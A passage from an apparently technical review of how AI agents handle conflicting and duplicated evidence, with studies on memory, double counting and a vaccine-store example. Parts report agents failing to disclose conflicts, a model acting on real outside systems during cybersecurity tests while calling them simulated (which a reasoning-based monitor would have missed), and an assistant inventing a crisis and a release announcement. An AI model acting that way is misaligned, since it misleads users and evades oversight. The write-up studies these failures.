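The researchers also gave five models the complete memories, so that storage failures couldn't explain their mistakes. Two other models graded each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities, and even the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. Models were better at recognising a conflict than at acting on it, and every model was weakest at asking for the missing information. In cases about changing habits, they scored above 3.5 for sticking to the facts but about 1 or less for expressing suitable confidence and for asking. A model might correctly recount that a user had repeatedly started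 and abandoned an exercise routine, then recommend another as if the user would keep to it.

Simple rules did not solve this. Choosing the latest value, the majority or the highest-ranked source always produces an answer, even when the evidence doesn't support one. When the researchers applied majority voting, 28.0% of cases were ties. Yang and colleagues instead had the model first decide how to act: commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, defer or suggest a reversible action. This improved Claude Sonnet 5's responses but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's about the same overall.

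TANGLE rewards caution in every case because none of its conflicts has an answer, so it can't show how often the same caution would delay a request the agent could have handled.

### Settled without comment

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested agents that were given both a memory of the user's preferences and history and a conflicting skill file, which contains a developer's instructions for a type of task. In one scenario, the memory names an old server for the user's software, the skill file requires a new one, and the user only tells the agent to deploy the software. Many of these conflicts are between instructions rather than observations, but in both cases the agent has two incompatible statements and no rule for choosing between them.

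Across 1,383 runs of three open-weight models, the agent did not disclose the conflict in 89.0% of runs, mentioned it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%.

The 89.0% probably overstates how often agents fail to disclose a conflict in ordinary use. In 887 runs the agent acted through a tool call, almost always without text, whereas a deployed agent would normally write to the user afterwards. In the 506 runs with text, the agent still failed to disclose the conflict 70% of the time. Pandey used a keyword rule to find disclosures, which counts an unusually worded disclosure as silence. Errors of that kind make the rates of silence too high, although Pandey calls the rates lower bounds.

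The models' choice between the two sources was partly arbitrary. When Pandey moved the skill file closer to the user's request, the models followed it more often in all six comparisons involving facts or procedures. Telling the models that the skill file takes precedence made the two larger ones follow it more often, but it also made GPT-OSS-20B stop to ask less often, in 11 of 53 written responses instead of 31 of 79. When a user's memory prohibited an action that the skill file required, the rule raised the rate at which the same model obeyed the skill file from 28% to 90%. A rule for settling conflicts should therefore also tell the agent to report them, and it needs an exception for irreversible actions.

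Unreported conflicts also occur in commercial products. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a check for correctness. It set aside 112 answers with weak citations. In 32 of the other 144 (22%), the assistant ignored a conflict in the evidence it had retrieved.

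A check can miss conflicting observations if it pools all the evidence and accepts any claim that something in the pool supports. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with each document separately. Suppose probe A supports the claim "the store is between 2 and 8 °C" and probe B contradicts it. A pooled check would pass the claim, while ConflictScore would mark it as disputed. On the researchers' own test set, the method recognised 90% of conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the other cases.

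### When the newest value is wrong

An agent that settles conflicts by taking the newest value needs correct dates. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trust Gap* on four small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, a current calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B, but a stored note puts it in Room A.

The three larger models almost always ignored a plain old note. The researchers then made the note look increasingly credible, partly by dating it later than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the largest model chose Room A every time and the smallest 63% of the time. The larger models could read the dates correctly, which may be why the false date misled them. Trusting the newer of two records is often sensible, so the error came more from the false date than from poor reasoning.

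Labeling each item with its source and time raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%. Removing the outdated note from the model's input raised accuracy to 100%, but that requires a separate way to identify which note is outdated. The models tested are far smaller than those behind most current agents, so the percentages may not hold for those agents.

### Observations that contradict the brief

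An agent's instructions can also be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it, so their observations conflicted with their instructions.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers later showed each tool output, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in its written reasoning at only about 1% of its actions.

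Those two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies whether each output was real, and nobody had asked the model during the incident. Even unprompted, though, the model described the outputs as part of the simulation in its reasoning for 72% of the actions, and didn't address whether they were real for 27%. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often, but its behaviour hardly changed. It abandoned its original plan only after an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

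In another incident, however, an internal research model eventually concluded that its surroundings were real and stopped.

Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A conflict check should therefore examine the observations before it sees the agent's explanation of them. The log can record statements from the brief as claims with a source, such as "no internet access, according to the instructions", so that the harness can compare later observations with them. If the vaccine agent's instructions describe probe B as unreliable, it would help to log that as a claim too, because an agent that takes it as settled might dismiss every warm reading.

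### Keeping both claims

Overwriting is the easiest of the four losses to prevent, because software can keep both values. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) presents a memory that never erases a claim. If one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, the memory returns both dates and marks them as a conflict. An agent can withdraw a claim that turns out to be wrong, or choose one date for its current task, without changing the history.

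The researchers compared StateFuse with simpler memories on 282 questions about conflicting facts. StateFuse exposed every conflict, whereas a memory that kept only the latest value exposed none. A plain log of all the values also exposed none, because it didn't mark which entries conflicted.

All of these memories were right 97.5% of the time, since the latest fact was usually correct. When Volkov and colleagues made StateFuse abstain on close conflicts, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, and it gave up about 92 correct answers to avoid a single wrong one.

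Another test had 50 artificial tasks and let every system verify some facts before acting. Systems that kept both values and abstained when uncertain completed all the tasks. The system that kept only the latest value completed 60% and acted confidently on wrong information in the rest. A simple list of both values did as well as StateFuse in both tests, so most of the benefit comes from keeping both values and using them cautiously rather than from StateFuse's more elaborate design.

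There is a good case for settling many conflicts. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that if contradictions remain in memory indefinitely, later agents have no principled way to choose between them. A reader who meets hundreds of open conflicts will probably start ignoring them. The best rule depends on why the values differ:

| Conflict | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
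| An old deadline and a revised one | Use the newer, if the dates are reliable |
| A recently tested probe and an untested one | Use the tested probe |
| Two probes that differ by less than their margin of error | Use the average |
| Two equally trusted probes that differ by more | Leave the conflict open and act cautiously |

Several recent designs keep a usable answer and a record of the alternatives. *MoM* (2026) stores one current value for each item, along with the values it replaced and their sources. But if two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing indicates which takes precedence, it keeps both until a later message resolves the conflict. *WorldDB* (2026) stores each fact together with the decision that resolved any conflict about it. In *LEDGER*, the language model only proposes claims, and the choice between them follows fixed rules and a ranking of sources.

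Recording the rule used to settle a conflict makes a bad rule much easier to correct. If someone discovers that the "tested" probe was tested incorrectly, they can find every conflict that was settled using its reading.

### Why 6.7 °C is the wrong answer

Averaging is reasonable when two sensors measure the same thing with small random errors. Suppose probes A and B are each accurate to within 0.5 °C. In the same spot, two working probes can then differ by at most 1.0 °C. If they returned 4.0 and 4.6, an average of 4.3 would be fine. On day 25 they differ by 5.4 °C, so something else must explain the difference:

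| Explanation | Actual temperature | Are the vaccines safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe B reads 5.4 °C too high | 4.0 °C | Yes |
| Probe A reads 5.4 °C too low | 9.4 °C | No |
| Both probes are right, but they are on different shelves | 4.0 °C near A, 9.4 °C near B | Not those near B |
| Probe A reads 2.7 °C too low and B 2.7 °C too high | 6.7 °C | Yes |

The average is right only in the last case, which requires two large errors that happen to cancel. If the shelves differ, both probes are right, and choosing one over the other would also be a mistake.

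Swapping the probes is an easy way to find out more. If probe A then returns 9.4 and probe B returns 4.0, the same shelf still reads warm, so the refrigerator is cooling unevenly. If each probe repeats its old reading in its new place, at least one is faulty, and the ice-water test can show which.

The agent should act on the warmer reading and protect the vaccines while it waits for the result. If moving them to another refrigerator costs $50 and losing them would cost $10,000, the move is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of losing them by more than 0.5 percentage points. With one of two trusted probes at 9.4 °C, the reduction is easily that large.

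The harness should also create a conflict record as soon as the difference exceeds 1.0 °C:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Temperature in the store, day 25, 14:00 |
| Observations | Probe A: 4.0 °C; probe B: 9.4 °C, with links to both original records |
| Largest expected difference | 1.0 °C |
| Status | Open |
| Temporary rule | Act on the warmer reading |
| Next step | Move the vaccines, then swap the probes |
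| Responsible | The person on duty |

The last field prevents an open conflict from becoming another unread note. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has a similar procedure. An agent with conflicting evidence can formally abstain, and the system records the abstention and refers the matter to a suitable person or group.

While the status is open, every handoff should include both readings, their sources and the temporary rule. A summary can shorten the explanation but shouldn't replace the two readings with one number. The daily summary might read "probe A 4.0 °C, probe B 9.4 °C, cause unknown, vaccines moved at 14:20". If the swap shows that the upper shelf is too warm, the harness adds that result and the time to the conflict record and marks the record as resolved. Both readings stay in the log because someone still has to work out how long the vaccines on that shelf were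 above 8 °C.

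## When does one observation get counted as several?

Keeping both readings in a conflict record doesn't settle how much weight each deserves. An agent gives a reading too much weight when it double counts one that appears in several of its records. People make the same mistake, as Bara (2026) notes in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. In experiments by the economists Enke and Zimmermann, participants systematically double counted information from a common source.

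### Six reports that agree

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. For a report that is right with probability r, that ratio is r / (1 − r). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so after n agreeing reports:

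log(new odds) = log(old odds) + n × log(r / (1 − r))

The formula assumes that the reports err independently, meaning that once you know the truth, learning that one report is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong.

Suppose an agent has six reports that the vaccine store is too warm, each is 65% reliable, and the odds beforehand were even. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86, so six raise them to about 41 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. But if the six are copies of two independent reports, only two count, and the odds are about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77.5%. An agent that counts all six would put its chance of being wrong at 2.4% when it is actually 22.5%.

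The error keeps growing as the agent counts more copies. Ten copies of one such report would raise its confidence to 99.8%, although the evidence still supports only 65%.

### Between a copy and a new report

Many related reports fall somewhere between copies and independent evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models these cases with two sources that each hold a view on a yes-or-no question. Each view is right with probability a. Each source sends three reports of its view, and each report garbles the view with probability e. The dependence, δ, is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0 the reports err independently, and at δ = 1 they are in effect copies. A single report is right 65% of the time at every level of δ.

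At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. Three reports from one source can agree on "too warm" because the source holds that view and no report garbled it, or because the source holds the opposite view and all three did. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³] ≈ 0.387 / 0.135 ≈ 2.87

A single report has a ratio of 1.86, and log 2.87 / log 1.86 is about 1.70, so the three reports are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Six agreeing reports from two such sources are worth 3.4, which gives a probability of about 89%.

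| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability after six reports from two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% |

More reports from the same source soon stop helping. At δ = 0.3, a thousand agreeing reports would leave no doubt about the source's conclusion, but the source is right only 74.9% of the time, so the thousand reports together would be worth less than 1.8 independent ones.

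Measurements such as temperatures follow a similar rule. If k readings have normally distributed errors of equal variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k. The readings are therefore worth this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Shao and colleagues credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. Three readings with ρ = 0.3 count as 1.875 independent readings, slightly more than the 1.702 for yes-or-no reports, so one formula doesn't fit every kind of evidence.

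The correlation ρ is between errors, not between readings. Two accurate probes in the same refrigerator rise and fall together because the temperature does, and that agreement is real evidence. Counting both readings in full becomes double counting when the probes tend to make the same errors.

Repeated readings from a single probe usually share part of their error. If the probe's calibration error has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and each reading has a further random error of 0.4 °C, the correlation between the errors of any two readings is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36. If the store stays at a steady temperature, 24 hourly readings are then worth 24 / (1 + 23 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent ones. The standard error of their mean is about 0.31 °C, but an agent that treated the errors as independent would calculate 0.10 °C.

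### An estimate that returns as news

Engineers who combine sensor data encountered an especially bad form of double counting, which they call data incest, long before language models existed. It occurs when an estimate travels through a network and returns to its source, which treats it as new information. Bara traces the problem to work on distributed estimation, including a 2003 paper by McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy.

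Suppose one agent estimates the store's temperature as 5.0 °C with a variance of 1. It sends the estimate to a second agent, which has no thermometer and repeats the estimate in a report. If the first agent treats the report as an independent estimate, its average remains 5.0 °C but its calculated variance halves. After ten such exchanges the variance is 1/1,024, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 °C, even though nobody has taken another reading.

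*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies this research to language-model agents and proves that agents that decide in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions, eventually all make the same decision. After that, another agent's agreement adds no evidence, because that agent would have agreed whatever it had observed.

If it is known what evidence the estimates share, the harness can remove the duplicate. For example, suppose two agents both saw a reading that multiplies the odds by 3, and each also has a private reading that multiplies them by 2. Starting from even odds, each agent reports 6 to 1. Multiplying their reports gives 36 to 1, which counts the shared reading twice. Dividing by 3 gives the correct 12 to 1.

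*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tested pooling with a correction for shared evidence in a machine-monitoring task. The corrected pooling recovered the exact probability for all 32 possible patterns of observations with two Qwen models. In another task, agents had to judge whether separate specifications were compatible. Corrected pooling got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60. The agents had reported their probabilities correctly, but those probabilities left out details that mattered only in combination. A harness should therefore pass on the original observations where it can.

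If nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariances P₁ and P₂ (for a single quantity, their variances), the combined estimate x and its covariance P are:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The inverse P⁻¹ measures certainty, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the result as certain as possible. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds the two certainties in full. Here the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, so combining an estimate with a copy of itself returns the same estimate with the same certainty. If neither input understates its uncertainty, the result doesn't either, however correlated the inputs are.

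Covariance intersection gains too little certainty from combining estimates that are independent. When two equally accurate probes measure the same temperature, for example, its result is no more certain than one probe's reading. It is more useful when the estimates have different strengths, such as when one locates a vehicle well from north to south and the other from east to west.

### Repetition persuades models

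Language models don't apply these formulas unless asked, and repetition often sways them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) had models judge false news reports about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted a claim 6% of the time after one report and 71% after three identical copies. For phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model, though Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account.

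The effect persisted when the models could answer "unsure" as well as "true" or "false". With that option, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Rewording a report seems to make it look like a separate one. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes a test, *GroupQA*, with a similar result. Paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more readily than the same number of different documents did. None of the judges named here is a leading model of late 2026.

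Repeating true statements can also make an agent less accurate. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gave a model everything a group of agents knew. Facts that only one agent had known appeared once, while facts that all of them had known appeared up to eight times. On a set of puzzles, eight copies cut accuracy from 75% to 25% for one small model and from 54% to 9% for another. On HiddenBench, a test of pooling hidden information, the drops were smaller, from 78% to 70% and from 67% to 44%. The models had all the information they needed, but the repetition apparently led them to give too little weight to the other facts.

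Adding agents doesn't prevent one observation from being counted several times if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that groups reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the decision was made by majority vote or by a judge model that could read the original material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sharing a model, a tool or a collection of documents also makes agents' errors more alike.

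New outside evidence can stop agents from counting repeated claims as independent confirmation. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents read one another's answers over five rounds. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2% with a defence that checked claims externally, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them. Because the defence combined these measures, the overall figure doesn't show how much the external checks contributed.

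### How a memory echoes

A single agent can produce the copies itself. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested when this happens. They used 190 questions and four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem), and planted one wrong answer per question in the memory. Each question then had three possible histories:

- **Once.** The memory stores the wrong answer and nothing else happens to it.
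- **Read.** The agent retrieves it six times but writes nothing.
- **Write.** The agent retrieves it six times and stores a new note based on it each time.

Afterwards the researchers added the same verified correction to every memory, ran 30 more searches that wrote nothing, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer the question.

To measure how much of a search result the wrong answer occupies, they defined Echo Density:

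ED = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ

Here r is a record's rank, and wᵣ = 1 / log₂(r + 1) gives higher-ranked records more weight. bᵣ is 1 if the record descends from the planted answer and 0 otherwise, and sᵣ is the record's similarity to that answer. If the planted answer is first in a list of four records and the other three are unrelated to it, ED is 1 / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43), or 0.39.

| History | Notes derived from the wrong answer | ED before the correction | Answers that repeated the old claim | Correct answers |
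|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0 | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Read | 0 | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Write | 6 | 0.93 | 20–23% | 64–68% |

Reading had no effect because it left the database unchanged. The next search found the same single record and ranked it the same way. Each write added a record that matched the question about as well as the original did, so after six writes, records derived from one claim filled nearly the whole list. The correction then competed with seven records instead of one. ED fell to about 0.70 after the correction and was still about 0.65 to 0.67 after 30 more searches.

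The experiment shows what write-back can do but doesn't measure how often it happens. The harness wrote a note after every retrieval, and some notes explicitly stated that they repeated the old answer for future use. The competing records were also very weak, since the examples state that they contain no answer to the question. On the other hand, the planted answers came from other questions and were often absurd. For a question about where a woman had moved from, one memory contained the answer "abstract art". A plausible mistake, such as an incorrect safe temperature, might be harder for an agent to reject.

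### What the remedy needs

Li and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy that changes only what the agent sees, not the stored records. First, the harness groups records into source families and shows at most one record from each. Second, if a verified correction has replaced a family's claim, the harness stops showing any of that family's records as current evidence. Third, the harness gives the agent the verified answer and checks the agent's reply against it.

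Overall, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. It would be easy to credit the source families, but adding the parts separately gives a different picture:

| What the harness did (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | Correct answers | Answers that repeated the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| Showed one record per family | 65.1% | 9.5% |
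| Blocked corrected claims | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Did both | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Did both and supplied the verified answer | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Also checked the reply | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Showing one record per family made the agent much less accurate, apparently because it removed useful context. Blocking corrected claims nearly eliminated the old answers but didn't lead to more correct ones. Accuracy rose only when the harness supplied the verified answer, which is a much easier way to improve a test score than weighing evidence properly. The full remedy raised accuracy to 100% with A-MEM and Mem0, but by only about two percentage points with the other two systems.

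The 82.5% starting point is also an average of the read history, in which agents were already right 98.4% of the time, and the write history, in which they were right about two-thirds of the time. The simplest way to prevent the problem may be to stop agents from storing a new note each time they reread an old one.

When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points on shopping and medical questions, but lowered it from 78.5% to 69.0% on a travel-planning task, where agents never repeated the old answer anyway. The benchmark supplied the source families, which a real harness would have to record or work out.

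### An instruction to count each source once

A simpler safeguard is to tell the agent to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this in their setup with two sources that each give three reports. They gave the language models every relevant probability, so each case had an exact answer, and told them to use only the earliest report from each source.

Before testing any language model, the researchers calculated how far each counting rule's answer would be from the exact one. The table gives the average squared error in the probability, so 0.04 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 percentage points.

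| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority view once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

Counting only each source's earliest report is exact when the reports are copies but does much worse when they err independently. Taking each source's majority view is at least as good at every level, because the earliest report may disagree with most of the others. At δ = 0.3, it already does better than counting every report.

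In the 744 cases with independent errors, the instruction told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to discard good evidence. Both models followed it every time, and this alone raised their average squared error by 0.044. Without the instruction, they had been almost exactly right in every case but one.

The instruction did help some models. When all three reports from a source were effectively copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent reports instead of 1. The instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030 in those cases, but increased it by about the same amount when errors were independent. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's result in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. Its answers had been too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them towards the right answer more or less by accident.

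A better instruction was that a copy adds nothing, a new report from the same source may add something, and the agent should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This almost never made any of the four models worse, but it improved Haiku's handling of copies by only 0.003 instead of 0.030.

In practice, agents rarely know how strongly their sources depend on each other. When the researchers replaced the exact figure for this dependence with a description in words and withheld the related probabilities, Opus 5.5 matched the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. The models can evidently do the arithmetic, but they can't supply the missing numbers themselves.

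Statements about sources can also lead models to underweight evidence that deserves its full weight. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a study of how models count restated evidence. According to Shao and colleagues' summary of the paper, such statements reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. One 65% reliable report is worth 0.62, so the loss is modest, but it could add up over many documents.

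### Knowing the source and using it

Medical reviewers have long dealt with double counting, because one clinical trial often produces several papers. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all reports of the same study and keep the useful information from each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow the same principle.

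One case concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The researchers first give the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE, which is the only one of the two that provides independent support.

When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 both papers and asked which came from an independent study, it chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical topics. In separate conversations, when they gave it only the later analysis and asked it to assess the combined evidence, it marked the analysis as independent support in all 15 attempts. It did recognise exact repeats, so the errors arose with new papers about patients who had already been studied in earlier ones.

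Adding study labels and an instruction to group the evidence by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none on each of two further topics. GPT-5.5 still counted the independent trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, continued to make the error every time.

The study covers only a few topics, and repeated attempts at the same question give little evidence about how the model would do on others. The study also scored whether the model called a paper independent, but not whether its final medical judgement was wrong. A second analysis of a good trial can be worth reading, and the drug may well work. But GPT-5.5 could identify the shared source when asked directly, and didn't use that knowledge when assessing the papers. The harness should therefore group papers by trial number before the model weighs them.

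### Similar wording is a poor guide

Bara shows that, without trial numbers, a harness can't in general detect copies by comparing their text. Three analysts may write different arguments from one credit report, while three others write nearly identical arguments from separate evidence. The two cases support different conclusions, but you can't tell them apart from the arguments alone.

Bara defines a redundant report mathematically. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports so far and Z a new one. Z adds nothing if:

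I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under this condition, anyone who already has R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many. The definition doesn't depend on wording, so a completely rewritten report can meet it.

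In experiments with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, Bara had agents extract information from artificial documents, then calculated ranges for the true value as if the agents' reports were independent. With one report from one document, the range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports from the same document, this fell to 26.3% because the ranges were too narrow. Using 16 separate documents removed the problem.

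The agents also made similar mistakes when they read the same document, with a correlation of 0.719. By the Gaussian formula, 32 readings with that correlation reduce reading errors only as much as 1.4 independent readings would. Rereading can't reduce any error in the document itself.

Bara then changed the wording and the true number of sources separately. Changing the wording shifted a text-comparison program's estimate of the number of sources by 1.43 on average. A fourfold change in the true number shifted the estimate by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the program was measuring style. A harness needs to log each record's ancestry when it creates the record, because the ancestry may be impossible to reconstruct later.

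### When to deduplicate, discount or do neither

Parent links, which store what each record came from, show that two records are related but not how closely their errors are. The right treatment depends on both:

| Relationship | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or paraphrase | A note that repeats a logged reading | Count once |
| Calculated from other records | The mean of two probes | Count the inputs and give the result no extra weight |
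| New observations with some shared error | Hourly readings from one probe | Discount |
| New observations with separate errors | Two probes that staff calibrated separately | Count in full |
| Unknown | Two old notes without sources | Calculate the answer both ways |

In the last case, the agent can do the calculation twice, first treating the notes as copies of one reading and then as independent readings. If both results lead to the same action, it doesn't matter whether the notes are copies. If the vaccines look safe only when the agent counts the notes as independent, it should find the original reading or take a new one.

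Discounting requires an estimate of the correlation, ideally from periods when somebody knew the true temperature. Even a rough estimate is often better than assuming the correlation is 0 or 1. Ordinary code can do the calculation and give the agent the result, so the system doesn't have to rely on an instruction that helps one model and harms another.

Several records of the same observation should count as one piece of evidence, but the agent should still be able to see all of them. A later paper about a trial may report a side effect that the first one omitted, and a second copy of a reading may show that somebody altered the first. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that hiding all but one record can deprive an agent of context it needs.

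### Probe A in four records

On day 12, probe A was stuck, and the agent's daily summary, based on C, called the store normal. Suppose the agent rereads that summary the next morning and adds the note "Store normal yesterday."

| Record | Came from | Apparent vote | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A: 4.1 °C | The probe | In range | Yes |
| Probe B: 9.3 °C | The probe | Too warm | Yes |
| C: 6.7 °C | Probes A and B | In range | No |
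| Daily summary: normal | C | In range | No |
| Morning note: normal | Daily summary | In range | No |

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know that probe A is stuck, starts from even odds and treats every record as 90% reliable. Each record then multiplies or divides the odds by 9. After the daily summary, three records support the store having been in range and one opposes it, so the odds are 81 to 1 that it was. The morning note raises them to 729 to 1. If each probe is counted only once, the two cancel out and the odds stay even.

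The extra note could change what the agent does. At the costs assumed earlier, moving the vaccines is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing them by more than 0.5 percentage points. At odds of 81 to 1, the agent estimates a 1.2% chance that the store was too warm, which justifies the move if a warm store would ruin the vaccines. Just rereading its own summary moves the agent's odds to 729 to 1, which lowers its estimate to 0.14%, so it leaves the vaccines where they are.

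A rule that shows one record per source family could still fail here, because C belongs to the families of both probes. If the harness chose C to represent them, the agent would see only 6.7 °C. The harness should use a calculated value only when an original reading is missing. For example, if probe B's record disappeared but probe A's survived, the agent could use C to recover the lost reading as 2 × 6.7 − 4.1 = 9.3 °C.

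Once the check for identical readings flags probe A, the harness can follow the parent links from C to the summary and the morning note. It can then withdraw all three, along with the probe's 49 hourly records of 4.1 °C from 14:00 on day 10 to 14:00 on day 12. They all stay in the log, but none counts as evidence about the current temperature.

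## How did these failures combine in a system that ran for months?

Experiments usually plant one fault at a time, so they rarely show how one failure leads to another. In June 2026, Wei Wu published a study of faults that occurred naturally in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant, in constant use since March, has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest and a nightly synthesis of saved notes, and a memory that later jobs read. Over eight weeks, Wu wrote up 22 incidents, most of them failures that the system's own indicators had missed. In October, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reported on an attempt to catch such failures automatically.

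The June study covers one system with one human operator. Claude helped run the system, write up the incidents and write the paper. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent annotators, so the percentages may not hold for other systems. The chains of causes are more widely useful because the write-ups and code are public, and each link is a specific piece of software that other people can inspect.

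### From one bad character to a "platform crisis"

The nightly job looks for themes in about 290 notes. A language model first extracts the main points from the notes, and a second call combines these into a report. One report described a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The crisis was invented, and it came about like this:

1. Some text that the system had collected from the web contained a malformed character.
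2. The program that packaged the notes into a request crashed on that character, so the request was incomplete.
3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote this message to standard output, the channel that programs use for their results.
5. The script that had started the extraction saved everything on that channel as points from the notes.
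6. The second model call looked for themes in these "points" and wrote a confident analysis of trouble at a platform.
7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

At step 5 this became a silent sensor error, because an error message was now stored as ordinary data. At step 6 it became a confabulation. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the user receives a believable report instead of an error. Similarly, agents in controlled tests by Kaynar and colleagues confabulated most often when damaged data still looked usable.

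Programs also have a second channel, standard error, for diagnostic messages. Wu redirected the logging function to it by adding the characters ">&2" to one line. The script saved only standard output, so error messages could no longer reach the notes or the second model call. Wu also added a step to clean up malformed characters, but with that step alone, the script would still have saved other error messages as data, such as one caused by an expired password.

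However, the redirection doesn't alert anyone that some notes went unread. A failed extraction now leaves a blank, and the report may cover fewer notes. Wu later found that a report from the same pipeline listed 19 sources as analysed when four had never reached the model. Comparing the number of sources requested with the number the model received would expose both problems.

Ordinary software can also store errors as data. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure at Netflix in which a cache saved a temporary error and returned it to everyone who made the same request. The cached error was still recognisable as an error, whereas in Wu's system a language model received the error and turned it into prose.

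### A release that never happened

A model can also build a false story from true information. One evening, the digest job gave the model a list of research papers as background. The model inferred that the user's project had been released, and it announced a release to the community. The version number it gave was real but appeared only in the project's internal list of changes. It also made up a label for the source of the news.

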